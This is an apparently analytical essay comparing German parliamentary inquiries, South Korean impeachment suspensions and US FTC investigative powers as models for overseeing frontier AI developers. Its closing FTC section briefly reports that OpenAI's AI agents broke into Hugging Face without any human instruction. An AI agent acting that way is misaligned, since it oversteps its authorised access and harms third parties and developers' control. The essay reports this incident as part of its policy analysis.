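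After the 2013 election, the opposition parties could not reach a quarter even together, because they had only 127 seats. In April 2014 the Bundestag changed its rules of procedure so that 120 members could demand an inquiry, for that term only. The Greens and the Left then requested inquiries without the governing parties, including one into "cum-ex" share deals, in which banks and investors claimed refunds of tax they had never paid. The Left also asked the Constitutional Court to require stronger opposition rights permanently. The court refused in 2016, because the Basic Law sets the threshold at a quarter of members and gives opposition parties no special rights.

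The concession gave the opposition less power than it seemed to. In the inquiry into surveillance by the American National Security Agency, the opposition held two of the committee's eight seats, exactly a quarter, and its members wanted to question Edward Snowden, who had leaked the agency's files, in Berlin. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that they could not insist on this because their parties held less than a quarter of the Bundestag. Minority rights that depend on the majority's goodwill may fail as soon as the two sides seriously disagree.

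Since 2025 the opposition parties have together held enough seats to force an inquiry, but they are too divided to do so. The AfD, a far-right party, fell six seats short of a quarter at the election. The Greens and the Left together were nine short, and they refuse to work with the AfD. Those two parties wanted an inquiry into the purchase of masks by Jens Spahn, health minister during the pandemic, but lacked the votes. The Bundestag scheduled a first debate for 21 May on an AfD motion to investigate the attack on the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic (*Untersuchungsausschuss zu den Nord-Stream-Pipelines*, 2026). Such a motion needs a majority unless 158 members support it. Ismar wrote in *Warum es zurzeit keine Untersuchungsausschüsse gibt* that this could become the first term in seventy years without a committee of inquiry.

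Some German states make it easier to force an inquiry. Bavaria requires only a fifth of members, under the Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetz über die Untersuchungsausschüsse des Bayerischen Landtags* (1970). At the federal level a fifth would be 126 members, a threshold the AfD could meet alone and the Greens and the Left could meet together. Under the Landtag Baden-Württemberg's *Untersuchungsausschussgesetz*, either a quarter of the members or two parliamentary groups from different parties can force an inquiry. That rule would have given the Greens and the Left their inquiry in 2025, but the AfD still could not have forced one alone. Support from two parties is a reasonable sign that a suspicion is more than one party's obsession, but the rule would also shut out a large party that no other party will work with, even when its suspicion is right.

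By law, every parliamentary group has a seat on a committee of inquiry. Letting the majority choose the members is worse, because it can exclude opposition parties. The Bundestag elects the members of the panel that supervises the intelligence services, and each needs at least 316 votes. In May 2026 the candidates of the AfD and the Left fell short, which left a Green as the panel's only opposition member, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD und Linke wieder nicht ins Geheimdienst-Gremium gewählt* (2026).

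### Neue Heimat: may parliament seize a company's papers?

Neue Heimat was a non-profit housing company that belonged to the trade unions and owned several hundred thousand flats. In 1982 the magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed that its managers had enriched themselves at its expense. By 1986 it was so deep in debt that the unions sold it for one mark, though they soon had to take it back. That year the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry at the request of the governing parties. When the committee demanded internal papers, including minutes of supervisory board meetings, the companies concerned resisted. A court ordered the papers seized, and the dispute went to the Constitutional Court.

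In its ruling of 1 October 1987, the court held that a committee may investigate private companies if there is a sufficiently strong public interest in doing so. The companies' basic objection was that parliament exists to control the government and has no right to read a private firm's minutes. The court found sufficient public interest in this case because non-profit housing companies received considerable public funding or tax relief and had special legal duties in return.

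The court also accepted that a committee can have evidence seized, since Article 44 lets it use the rules of criminal procedure. A judge must order the seizure and check that the papers could be relevant to the inquiry and that the intrusion is proportionate. The committee can usually see documents containing business secrets if it can guarantee confidentiality.

This test gives parliament broad scope to investigate a company that has relied on public money. It is much less clear how the test applies to a firm that has never taken any and is of public interest only because its product might be dangerous. One can argue that danger to the public is a weightier interest than misuse of a tax break, and I think most courts would find that hard to reject, but the 1987 ruling did not have to decide it.

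The ruling came too late for the committee, which had reported in January 1987, the same month voters elected a new Bundestag.

### Wirecard: what an inquiry got from an auditor

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who reported irregularities.

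The Free Democrats, the Left and the Greens forced the inquiry. Together they had 216 seats, more than the 178 they needed, but again no two of the three would have been enough. They formally asked for an investigation of the government and its regulators, which avoided much of the argument over Neue Heimat. Parliament clearly has the right to examine BaFin, and a lawful inquiry can demand evidence from any private company that has relevant documents.

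EY's auditors at first refused to testify, citing their professional duty of confidentiality towards Wirecard. The company's insolvency administrator had released them from that duty, but they argued that the former managers also had to consent. In January 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the administrator's consent was enough, and auditors then testified. The committee also used its power to appoint an investigator, choosing the accountant Martin Wambach. His team reviewed EY's working papers on the Wirecard audits and found that EY had not followed up warning signs properly. EY opposed publication, and his report stayed classified until the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published it in November 2021.

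A politician could have learned little about the quality of an audit from those papers alone. The finding came from having both legal access to the papers and a specialist who could interpret them. Having both would matter at least as much with a frontier developer's test logs.

The head of the agency that supervises auditors told the committee he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into the case, and the government removed him. BaFin's president and his deputy left in early 2021. That summer, parliament gave BaFin stronger powers over company accounts. In 2023 the auditor supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Prosecutors put Wirecard's former chief executive on trial.

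It is hard to say how much of this the inquiry caused. Prosecutors were at work before it began, and in many countries BaFin's leaders would have lost their jobs after a collapse of this size. The share trading is the clearest case of the inquiry's influence, because it came out in testimony to the committee, but all the penalties were imposed by others.

### Inquiry as campaign

*Parlamentarische Untersuchungsausschüsse im Deutschen Bundestag* (Riede and Scheller 2013) describes a recurring charge in political debate that committees of inquiry help the opposition harass the government and manufacture scandal. Some inquiries fit this charge well. In December 2002, three months after losing an election, the CDU/CSU obtained one into whether the government had deceived voters about the state of the public finances. Ismar reports a fear that a stronger AfD would use inquiries in this way after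 the next election.

The handbook lists 17 committees that the Bundestag set up between the end of 1990 and mid-2016. Opposition parties alone requested eleven. Government and opposition parties jointly requested five, including the inquiry into how the police and intelligence services had failed to stop a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people. A governing majority requested the remaining one, which investigated illegal party donations and targeted the party that majority had just driven from office. A majority also requested the earlier Neue Heimat inquiry, which was awkward for the SPD because the party was close to the unions and an election was a few months away. Majorities could therefore still use inquiries for campaigning if minorities lost the power to force them.

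A partisan motive also does not make a finding false. The Wirecard inquiry ended three months before an election in which Scholz, the finance minister responsible for BaFin, was the SPD's candidate for chancellor. The three parties that had forced the inquiry held him politically responsible in a separate opinion, and the governing parties did not. Scholz went on to win the election. The evidence about the auditor was useful regardless of what anyone thought of him, and a majority protecting its finance minister would have had little reason to look for it.

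The complaint has more force when the target is a private company or a witness with no political role. A minister attacked in a hearing can answer just as publicly the next day, with a party's help, while a company may lose customers. Commerzbank, for example, decided in 2021 to replace EY as its auditor, about two years before the supervisor imposed any penalty. The Act lets people whom a report could seriously harm comment on it before publication, but evidence hearings are normally public, and newspapers have usually covered them for months by then.

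## South Korea: impeachment that suspends an official at once

In South Korea, a parliamentary majority can suspend a minister or a prosecutor within days, before anyone has established what that person did. Anyone the National Assembly impeaches loses the powers of their office until the Constitutional Court rules. The Assembly suspended thirteen people this way between February 2023 and December 2024. The court removed two of them and reinstated the other eleven.

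### From accusation to judgment

Article 65 of the constitution, translated in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, allows the impeachment of the president, ministers, judges, members of the audit board and other officials designated by ordinary laws, including prosecutors. The official must be accused of breaking the constitution or another law while doing their job. Under Article 113, removal requires the votes of six justices on a court that has nine when full.

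| Step | Most officials | The president |
|---|---|---|
| Propose impeachment | a third of the Assembly (100 of 300) | a majority (151) |
| Pass it, which suspends the official | a majority (151) | two thirds (200) |
| Remove the official | six justices | six justices |

On the usual reading of the law, the suspension starts when the official receives a copy of the impeachment resolution (The Asia Business Daily, *When Does President Yoon's Authority Suspension Begin If Impeachment Is Passed?*). From then on, nobody may dismiss the official or accept their resignation. A judgment against the official ends their tenure and bars them from public office for five years, but only the ordinary courts can impose a prison sentence.

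A German minister keeps running the ministry while a committee investigates their conduct. In South Korea, the Assembly's vote to impeach immediately suspends the official as an interim measure, without requiring any findings. The Assembly can investigate first, because Article 61 lets it demand documents and call witnesses, but it doesn't have to. It can also ask its judiciary committee to investigate, though the court confirmed in 2025 that this step is optional. The Assembly must vote within 72 hours of receiving notice of a motion, or the motion lapses (The Korea Times, 2024).

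The Assembly can also take a milder step under Article 63 and recommend that the president dismiss a minister, but the president can ignore the recommendation. In December 2022 it recommended dismissing Lee Sang-min, the interior minister, after 159 people died in a crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district. President Yoon Suk Yeol kept him, and two months later the Assembly impeached Lee. Recommending a minister's dismissal takes as many votes as impeaching the minister, so a determined majority has little reason to only recommend dismissal.

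The Assembly and the court also apply different tests. The Assembly must allege a violation of the law, but the Constitutional Court of Korea held in the 2004 case of President Roh Moo-hyun that only a grave violation justifies removal. The Assembly can therefore suspend an official for a real but minor violation, even though the court must then reinstate that official.

### Thirteen suspensions

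Yoon took office in May 2022 and faced an Assembly that the opposition Democratic Party controlled. The party brought 29 impeachment motions against 23 officials between February 2023 and December 2024, according to *Reflecting on the Eighth Dismissal of an Impeachment Petition* (2025), an Asia Business Daily column that is highly critical of the party. Earlier Assemblies had brought 21 in 74 years. Motions outnumbered officials partly because the party withdrew some in November 2023 and refiled them, The Asia Business Daily reported, and the court let this stand. Thirteen of the 29 motions passed.

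| Official | Impeached | Votes in the Assembly | Days suspended | Justices for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sang-min, interior minister | 8 Feb 2023 | 179 | 167 | 0 of 9 |
| Ahn Dong-wan, prosecutor | 21 Sep 2023 | 180 | 252 | 4 of 9 |
| Son Jun-sung, prosecutor | 1 Dec 2023 | 175 | 594 | 0 of 7 |
| Lee Jung-seop, prosecutor | 1 Dec 2023 | 174 | 272 | 0 of 9 |
| Lee Jin-sook, broadcasting regulator | 2 Aug 2024 | 186 | 174 | 4 of 8 |
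| Choe Jae-hae, head of the audit board | 5 Dec 2024 | 188 | 98 | 0 of 8 |
| Three Seoul prosecutors | 5 Dec 2024 | 185 to 187 | 98 each | 0 of 8 |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | 12 Dec 2024 | 202 | 371 | 9 of 9 |
| Park Sung-jae, justice minister | 12 Dec 2024 | 195 | 119 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | 14 Dec 2024 | 204 | 111 | 8 of 8 |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | 27 Dec 2024 | 192 | 87 | 1 of 8 |

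The eleven officials whom the court reinstated were suspended for a combined 2,057 days, or more than five and a half years. Son's suspension accounts for over a quarter of that, because the court paused his case while a criminal trial on related charges went through the appeal courts.

The Assembly accused the three Seoul prosecutors of improperly dropping a share-manipulation case against the president's wife, Kim Keon-hee. Every justice rejected the charge, including those the Democratic Party had recommended. According to the column, the party's lawyers had claimed that the chief prosecutor was at a press conference he did not attend. When the court pointed out that they had supplied no evidence, they asked it to obtain some. An investigation before the vote would have exposed both problems.

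Choe Jae-hae's case was less one-sided. The Assembly made sixteen allegations against him, and the court found that he had broken the law twice. He had let audit reports take effect without review by the board member in charge, and he had refused to show minutes to visiting members of the Assembly's judiciary committee. The justices did not consider either violation serious enough to remove him.

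The threat of suspension can also lead officials to leave office without any judgment. They may resign until they receive the impeachment resolution, and several have. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, resigned in December 2024 before the Assembly could vote. The finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, resigned on 1 May 2025, minutes before the vote on his impeachment.

### When the accuser can prolong the suspension

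The law gives the Constitutional Court 180 days to decide. Lawyers generally treat this limit as advisory (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). Four of the thirteen cases took longer.

Vacancies on the court can prolong a suspension. Lee Jin-sook was in her first week as chair of the Korea Communications Commission when the Assembly impeached her for taking decisions with only two of its five members in place. That October, three justices' terms ended, leaving six when the law required seven for a hearing. The Assembly had to choose the replacements. The Democratic Party wanted to pick two of the three, citing its 171 seats, but the governing People Power Party refused. The Korea Times' *3 Constitutional Court justices to retire, sparking fears of operational paralysis* (2024) pointed out that the Democratic Party had reasons to welcome the delay,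 since Lee would stay suspended during it.

Lee complained to the court that she faced an indefinite suspension with no trial. In response, the court temporarily set aside the seven-justice rule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook*. She returned to work in January 2025 after the justices split four to four, with the conservatives for her and the progressives against, according to the same newspaper's *Is the Democratic Party Facing an "Impeachment Boomerang"?*

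Vacancies also hurt the accusers, because removal takes six votes no matter how many justices are sitting. Six votes is two thirds of a full court of nine, three quarters of a court of eight, and all of a court of six.

### Which majority for an acting president?

Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president when the Assembly suspended Yoon on 14 December 2024. By then the Assembly had agreed to fill the three empty seats on the court that would try Yoon, but Han refused to appoint the justices it chose. On 27 December the Assembly impeached Han too, for this refusal, his handling of bills for special investigations, and his alleged complicity in Yoon's declaration of martial law.

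The motion got 192 votes, more than the 151 needed to impeach a prime minister but eight short of the 200 needed for a president. The Speaker ruled that 151 was enough. Han's supporters said the 200-vote threshold should apply because he was acting president. A court spokesman told The Asia Business Daily that the justices would have to settle the question, and that the prevailing view was that Han stayed suspended until they did.

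Choi Sang-mok took over as acting president and appointed two of the three justices, which brought the court to eight. On 24 March, 87 days after the impeachment vote, the court reinstated Han. One justice wanted to remove him, five voted to dismiss the case and two rejected the motion altogether, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). Those two held that the Assembly had needed 200 votes. JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reported that four justices found Han had acted unconstitutionally by not appointing the new justices, though not gravely enough to lose his post.

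In a separate case in April, the court upheld the Speaker's decision by six votes to two. If it had ruled the other way, Han's 87-day suspension would have been based on a failed vote.

### The removal of President Yoon

On the night of 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law and sent soldiers to the Assembly with orders to drag out its members. Enough members got into the building to vote to end martial law, and he lifted it after about six hours. A first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because nearly all of the governing party stayed away. A second passed a week later by 204 votes to 85, with twelve members of his own party in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. Yoon lost his powers that day, eleven days after the declaration.

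The justices first met on the case two days later, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Yoon Suk Yeol's Impeachment Trial*. They held eleven hearings between 14 January and 25 February and examined sixteen witnesses. According to The Diplomat's *What Exactly Is South Korea's Constitutional Court* (2025), the court said it set an unusually tight schedule to limit the harm from a "void of leadership", but it then took 38 days after the last hearing to deliver a verdict. It could not wait much longer because two of the eight justices were due to retire on 18 April, and a single dissent among the remaining six would have kept Yoon in office.

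On 4 April 2025, all eight Constitutional Court justices voted to remove President Yoon. They accepted all five of the Assembly's charges. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon for Abusing Emergency* (Won, 2025) lists the charges: the declaration of martial law, the use of troops and police against the Assembly, a decree that banned political activity, a search of the election commission without a warrant, and an attempt to track down former judges. Voters elected a successor on 3 June.

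The suspension came quickly, but the trial took 111 days, compared with 63 for Roh and 91 for President Park Geun-hye, whom the court removed in 2017. Much of the evidence was also unusually easy to find, since soldiers had broken into parliament on live television. Cho Ji-ho, the police chief who had ordered his officers to seal off the Assembly that night, waited more than a year for his verdict, which was also unanimous.

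### Abuse or a necessary check?

Yoon argued in court that the Assembly's impeachments were part of the crisis that had forced him to act. The justices rejected this argument. When he declared martial law, the Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions, but only two trials were in progress. But the verdict, which appears in English in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, also records a concern that the Assembly was using impeachment to put political pressure on the government on the basis of mere suspicion.

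The People Power Party called the Democrats "a serial impeachment offender", The Korea Times (2025) reported. The Asia Business Daily's columnist believes that the Democrats brought their motions knowing the court would reject them, and hints at an ulterior motive without naming it. Lee Jae-myung, then the Democrats' leader and now president, answered that the party had used its powers within the law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Reality of Impeachment Politics and Representative State Institutions*. After the court reinstated Choe and the three Seoul prosecutors, a Democratic spokesman told The Asia Business Daily that the rulings had confirmed some illegal acts. When Lee Sang-min won his case in 2023, the opposition complained that nobody had taken responsibility for the deaths in Itaewon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Opposing Reactions from Ruling and Opposition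 Parties to Lee Sang-min's Impeachment*.

The charge of abuse is convincing for the three Seoul prosecutors, because the party had almost no case against them. It is much weaker for Ahn Dong-wan, whom the party accused of prosecuting a man out of revenge, because four of the nine justices would have removed him. Han was leaving the court without enough justices to try the president, and it is hard to see what else the Assembly could have done about that in time.

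Counting the cases the party lost also exaggerates how many were groundless. The Constitutional Court unanimously reinstated Park Sung-jae, the justice minister, in April 2025, but a criminal court has since sentenced him to 25 years in prison for his part in the martial law. The justices may have seen less of the evidence. JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison* reports that Lee Sang-min was also sentenced, to seven years, but his conviction was for relaying orders to cut off power and water to critical media during martial law, so it does not vindicate his impeachment over Itaewon.

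### A threshold and a deadline for the suspension itself

A restriction that takes effect on accusation, whether it suspends a prosecutor or takes an AI model off the market, needs its own threshold and a deadline. Article 65 has neither, so the vote to impeach an official also suspends them, and the suspension lasts as long as the trial does.

Suspending someone before a verdict makes sense if they could do serious harm in the meantime. Yoon commanded the armed forces and had just used them against parliament. The Seoul prosecutors had already dropped the case against the president's wife, and suspending them for 98 days did not reopen it. A separate decision on suspension would have made the Assembly, or a judge, consider whether each official posed that kind of risk.

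An alternative rule would still let a majority of the Assembly send any official to trial, but require two thirds, or 200 votes, to suspend one. Of the thirteen officials, only Yoon and the police chief got that many votes, and they are the two the court removed. The opposition parties together never had more than 192 seats, so they needed votes from the government's side to reach 200. Thirteen cases are too few to prove much, and in 2004 two thirds of the Assembly voted to impeach Roh, whom the court reinstated. The higher threshold would also have left Han in charge and able to keep blocking appointments to the court. Germany requires two thirds to impeach its president and lets the judges decide whether to suspend him. Leaving suspension to judges would suit a case like Han's better, provided the official can't keep seats on the court empty.

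A 90-day limit on suspensions would have roughly halved the time that the eleven reinstated officials spent suspended. But it would also have let Yoon regain command of the army on 14 March 2025, three weeks before the court removed him. It would be safer to let the court extend a suspension, as long as it must give reasons each time and the suspension lapses if it does not.

Most reforms that Koreans have proposed deal with weak or repeated accusations. The Asia Business Daily's columnist wants impeachments to get a preliminary review like the one for constitutional complaints, which a panel of three justices screens within 30 days. Such a review could have sent the Seoul prosecutors back to work in January instead of March. In the Yoon case, Justice Cheong Hyung-sik called for a law to limit how often the Assembly can bring the same impeachment again. The existing ban covers only motions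 that the Assembly has rejected in the same session, and the Assembly can start a new session within days. By contrast, a Democratic Party bill of January 2023, which Na reported for Asia Economy, would have let a sponsor of the motion prosecute the case. The concern was that the chair of the judiciary committee, who normally does so, might not try very hard.

An ordinary law could make any of these changes. But automatic suspension is part of the constitution, so ending it would require both a referendum and the votes of two thirds of the Assembly.

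## The US Federal Trade Commission: from demanding documents to imposing a penalty

A single member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sign a demand that legally requires a company to hand over documents. But if the documents show a first violation of the general consumer-protection law, the FTC can usually only order the company to stop. It can seek a fine if the company later breaks that order.

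Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, at most three of whom may belong to the same party. Its main consumer law is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The section covers most businesses, including frontier developers, though it does not mention AI.

### From a letter to a fine

| Step | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff inquiry | FTC staff | A complaint, a news report or a hunch |
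| Resolution authorising compulsory process | The Commission | A majority vote |
| Civil investigative demand | One commissioner | A signature, under an existing resolution |
| Court order to comply | A federal judge | A relevant and reasonably clear demand |
| Complaint | The Commission | A majority vote and "reason to believe" the company broke the law |
| Order to stop | The Commission, after a trial before an administrative judge | Proof that a violation is more likely than not |
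| Civil penalty | A federal court | Usually, proof that the company broke an earlier order |

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, went through every step of the FTC's process except the penalty. In 2008 a security company called Tiversa found a LabMD billing file with the details of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network, and later told the FTC. Commission staff sent LabMD a letter with questions in January 2010. Nearly two years later, the FTC issued civil investigative demands, its form of subpoena.

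A civil investigative demand must describe the suspected conduct and name the law it may have broken. The company has at most 20 days to ask the Commission to cancel or narrow the demand. Such a petition normally goes on the public record, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has good reason to negotiate with the staff instead. A company that refuses to comply faces no penalty until a judge orders it to comply. LabMD petitioned the Commission and lost, and a federal judge enforced the demands in November 2012.

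The commissioners issued a complaint, the formal accusation, in August 2013. The Supreme Court had held in 1980 that a company cannot ask a court to review the Commission's "reason to believe" until the case is over, so LabMD had to go to trial before an administrative judge at the FTC. The judge dismissed the case in 2015 because he found Tiversa's evidence unreliable and saw no proof that the leak was likely to harm anyone. The FTC's lawyers appealed to the commissioners, who reversed his decision and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data-security programme. A federal appeals court struck down the order in 2018 because it did not specify clearly enough what LabMD had to do.

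LabMD had stopped operating in January 2014, and its owner blamed the cost of fighting the FTC. The case also illustrates an old complaint that the commissioners who vote to accuse a company later hear its appeal.

The FTC can avoid its own judge by suing in federal court, where it can ask for a preliminary injunction, the closest it comes to an interim measure. The court weighs the FTC's chance of winning and the public interest before granting one. The FTC therefore cannot take a model off the market on its own authority while it investigates. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it also cannot use this type of lawsuit to recover customers' money.

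In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. It paid nothing but accepted an order binding it for 20 years. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, later obtained data on tens of millions of users, and the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a fine of $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

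Some narrower laws, including the one that protects the online privacy of children under 13, allow a fine for a first violation. Congress has not passed such a law on the safety of frontier models for the FTC to enforce.

### One signature instead of a vote

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand only under a resolution that the Commission has adopted. If no existing resolution covers the subject, the staff must get a majority of the commissioners to approve a new one before compelling anything.

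On 21 November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 for a resolution covering products and services that use AI, claim to use it or claim to detect it. Until the resolution expires in November 2033, staff who suspect an AI company of deceiving or harming consumers can ask a single commissioner to sign a demand for documents, without first getting a vote of the full Commission. This avoids a delay and the risk that a divided Commission would refuse. Staff still need as much evidence as before.

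Three commissioners, all Democrats, passed the resolution. One has since left, and President Donald Trump dismissed the other two, but their Republican successors can still use it without another vote. The FTC has not published the demands it sent to AI companies in October 2026, so it is unclear whether they rest on this resolution, though their subject fits the resolution.

The resolution mainly speeds up investigations that the chair already wants. A demand needs the signature of only one commissioner out of five seats, but the staff draft the demands and work under the chair, so a commissioner from the other party would rarely have anything to sign. In Germany, forcing an inquiry takes a quarter of the Bundestag, which is a higher threshold, but that rule protects a minority against the majority. When the FTC adopted similar resolutions on other subjects in 2021, two Republican commissioners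 objected that the full Commission would lose its supervision of individual investigations. I think they had a point, because a vote makes the staff explain to several people why a company should be investigated.

### Studies that accuse nobody

The FTC can also compel companies to answer questions for a study, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In January 2024 it used this power to examine Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and limit chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. Such orders let the FTC study an industry "without pursuing a specific law enforcement action" (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

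A section 6(b) study normally ends in a report. It suits questions about a whole industry, such as how developers isolate their test systems, and an order does not accuse the company that receives it of wrongdoing. But the FTC says the findings can inform its later actions, so companies have reason to answer as carefully as they would in an investigation.

### Why a demand needs so little and a fine so much

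Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate on suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and then demanded detailed reports to check that they had obeyed, which two producers refused to supply. Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can ask questions before it has a case. The Supreme Court's ruling departed from a 1924 opinion in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused to let the FTC search tobacco companies' papers in the hope of finding a crime, a practice he called a fishing expedition.

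The demand must concern something the agency has authority to investigate, be reasonably definite and ask for relevant information. A judge applying this test does not consider whether the company probably broke the law. A developer could argue that 50 pages of questions are too burdensome, but the FTC's lack of proof would not excuse it from answering them.

Fines are different under the Constitution, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court applied that guarantee to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors, tried him before its own judge and ordered him to pay $300,000. By six votes to three, the court held that he was entitled to a jury, because the case closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for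 fraud.

*Jarkesy* changed little for the FTC, which already had to sue in federal court to obtain civil penalties. In those cases a jury can decide whether the company is liable, and the judge then sets the amount. The ruling matters more for proposals to create a new AI regulator that could fine companies without going to court.

The Supreme Court relaxed the rule on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury trial before the FCC could fine them, and lost by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), an agency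 may find a company liable and set a penalty without a jury, as long as the company owes nothing until a jury has considered the whole case afresh.

Both carriers had already paid. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the ruling punished them for obeying an order they believed was binding. The majority declined to decide whether they should get a refund. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the decision relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the communications law. Congress could write the same right into a law on AI. A regulator could then announce its findings and a sum soon after an investigation, which would put some pressure on the developer to settle. A developer willing to wait could still refuse to pay until it had lost in court.

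### A president who can dismiss the overseer

For most of its history the FTC had some protection from the White House, because the law allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Commissioner William Humphrey over differences of policy, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had no right to. That ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, became the legal basis for independent agencies throughout the federal government.

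In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic commissioners, without claiming that either had done anything wrong. Slaughter sued. Members of at least eight independent agencies brought similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court reasoned that the FTC performs executive functions, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will.

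On the same day, the court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, on the narrow ground that the administration had not given her a chance to answer the accusations against her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Even so, Congress probably could not protect the members of an independent federal AI commission from dismissal, because a body that investigates and sues companies looks much more like the FTC than like a central bank.

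After *Slaughter*, a president can stop an investigation of a company he favours by dismissing whoever refuses to drop it, or press for an investigation of a company he dislikes. The courts offer more protection against unfair investigations than against dropped ones, because they can refuse to enforce an improper demand and they decide on any fine. But since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have generally declined to review an agency's decision not to act, so if the FTC closed its investigation of OpenAI, it would be hard for anyone to make the agency reopen it.

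The FTC was following presidential policy on AI well before the ruling. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 it cancelled the resulting order, citing Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of FTC orders that might burden AI innovation.

A reasonable argument for presidential control is that voters can punish a president for what the FTC does, but they did not elect Slaughter. The argument is stronger for general policy than for a particular investigation, which voters usually know little about.

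The Commission had two members, both Republicans, when the Senate held a hearing on a prospective third, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer-protection work, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. When two members take part, both must agree before the FTC can issue a complaint, but either can sign a civil investigative demand. The president can dismiss both commissioners.

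### The investigation of AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

On 14 October, the FTC sent both companies subpoenas known as civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with their own records, which is how it usually builds a deception case.

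On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic published its application to sell shares to the public the same day, and warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm this. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is thin, since an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, though without naming the companies. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump set up to deal with AI, and the president can dismiss him at any time. Anthropic could therefore still complain about the investigation even if it were honest.

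The investigation also covers METR, the research group that published findings on the Hugging Face break-in, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). METR is a non-profit, and section 5 mostly applies to for-profit businesses, so it is more likely to be a witness than a suspect. Its notes could help the FTC check the companies' accounts of the break-in. But other outside researchers may hesitate to study the next incident if doing so brings them a long list of government questions.

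By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, and no date for the testimony. It had sent OpenAI an earlier demand in 2023, about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. That demand has not led to a complaint either.

Ferguson gave some idea of his legal theory on 25 September, when he argued that AI agents are tools, not independent actors that "break loose", and that the developers who instruct them are responsible for what they do. He also suggested that the FTC could use its powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches, The Straits Times reported in *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

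Ferguson said that reviews of the records had shown the agents following instructions. His account is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face, which no human had told OpenAI's agents to attempt. The disagreement may not matter much in court, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended harm.

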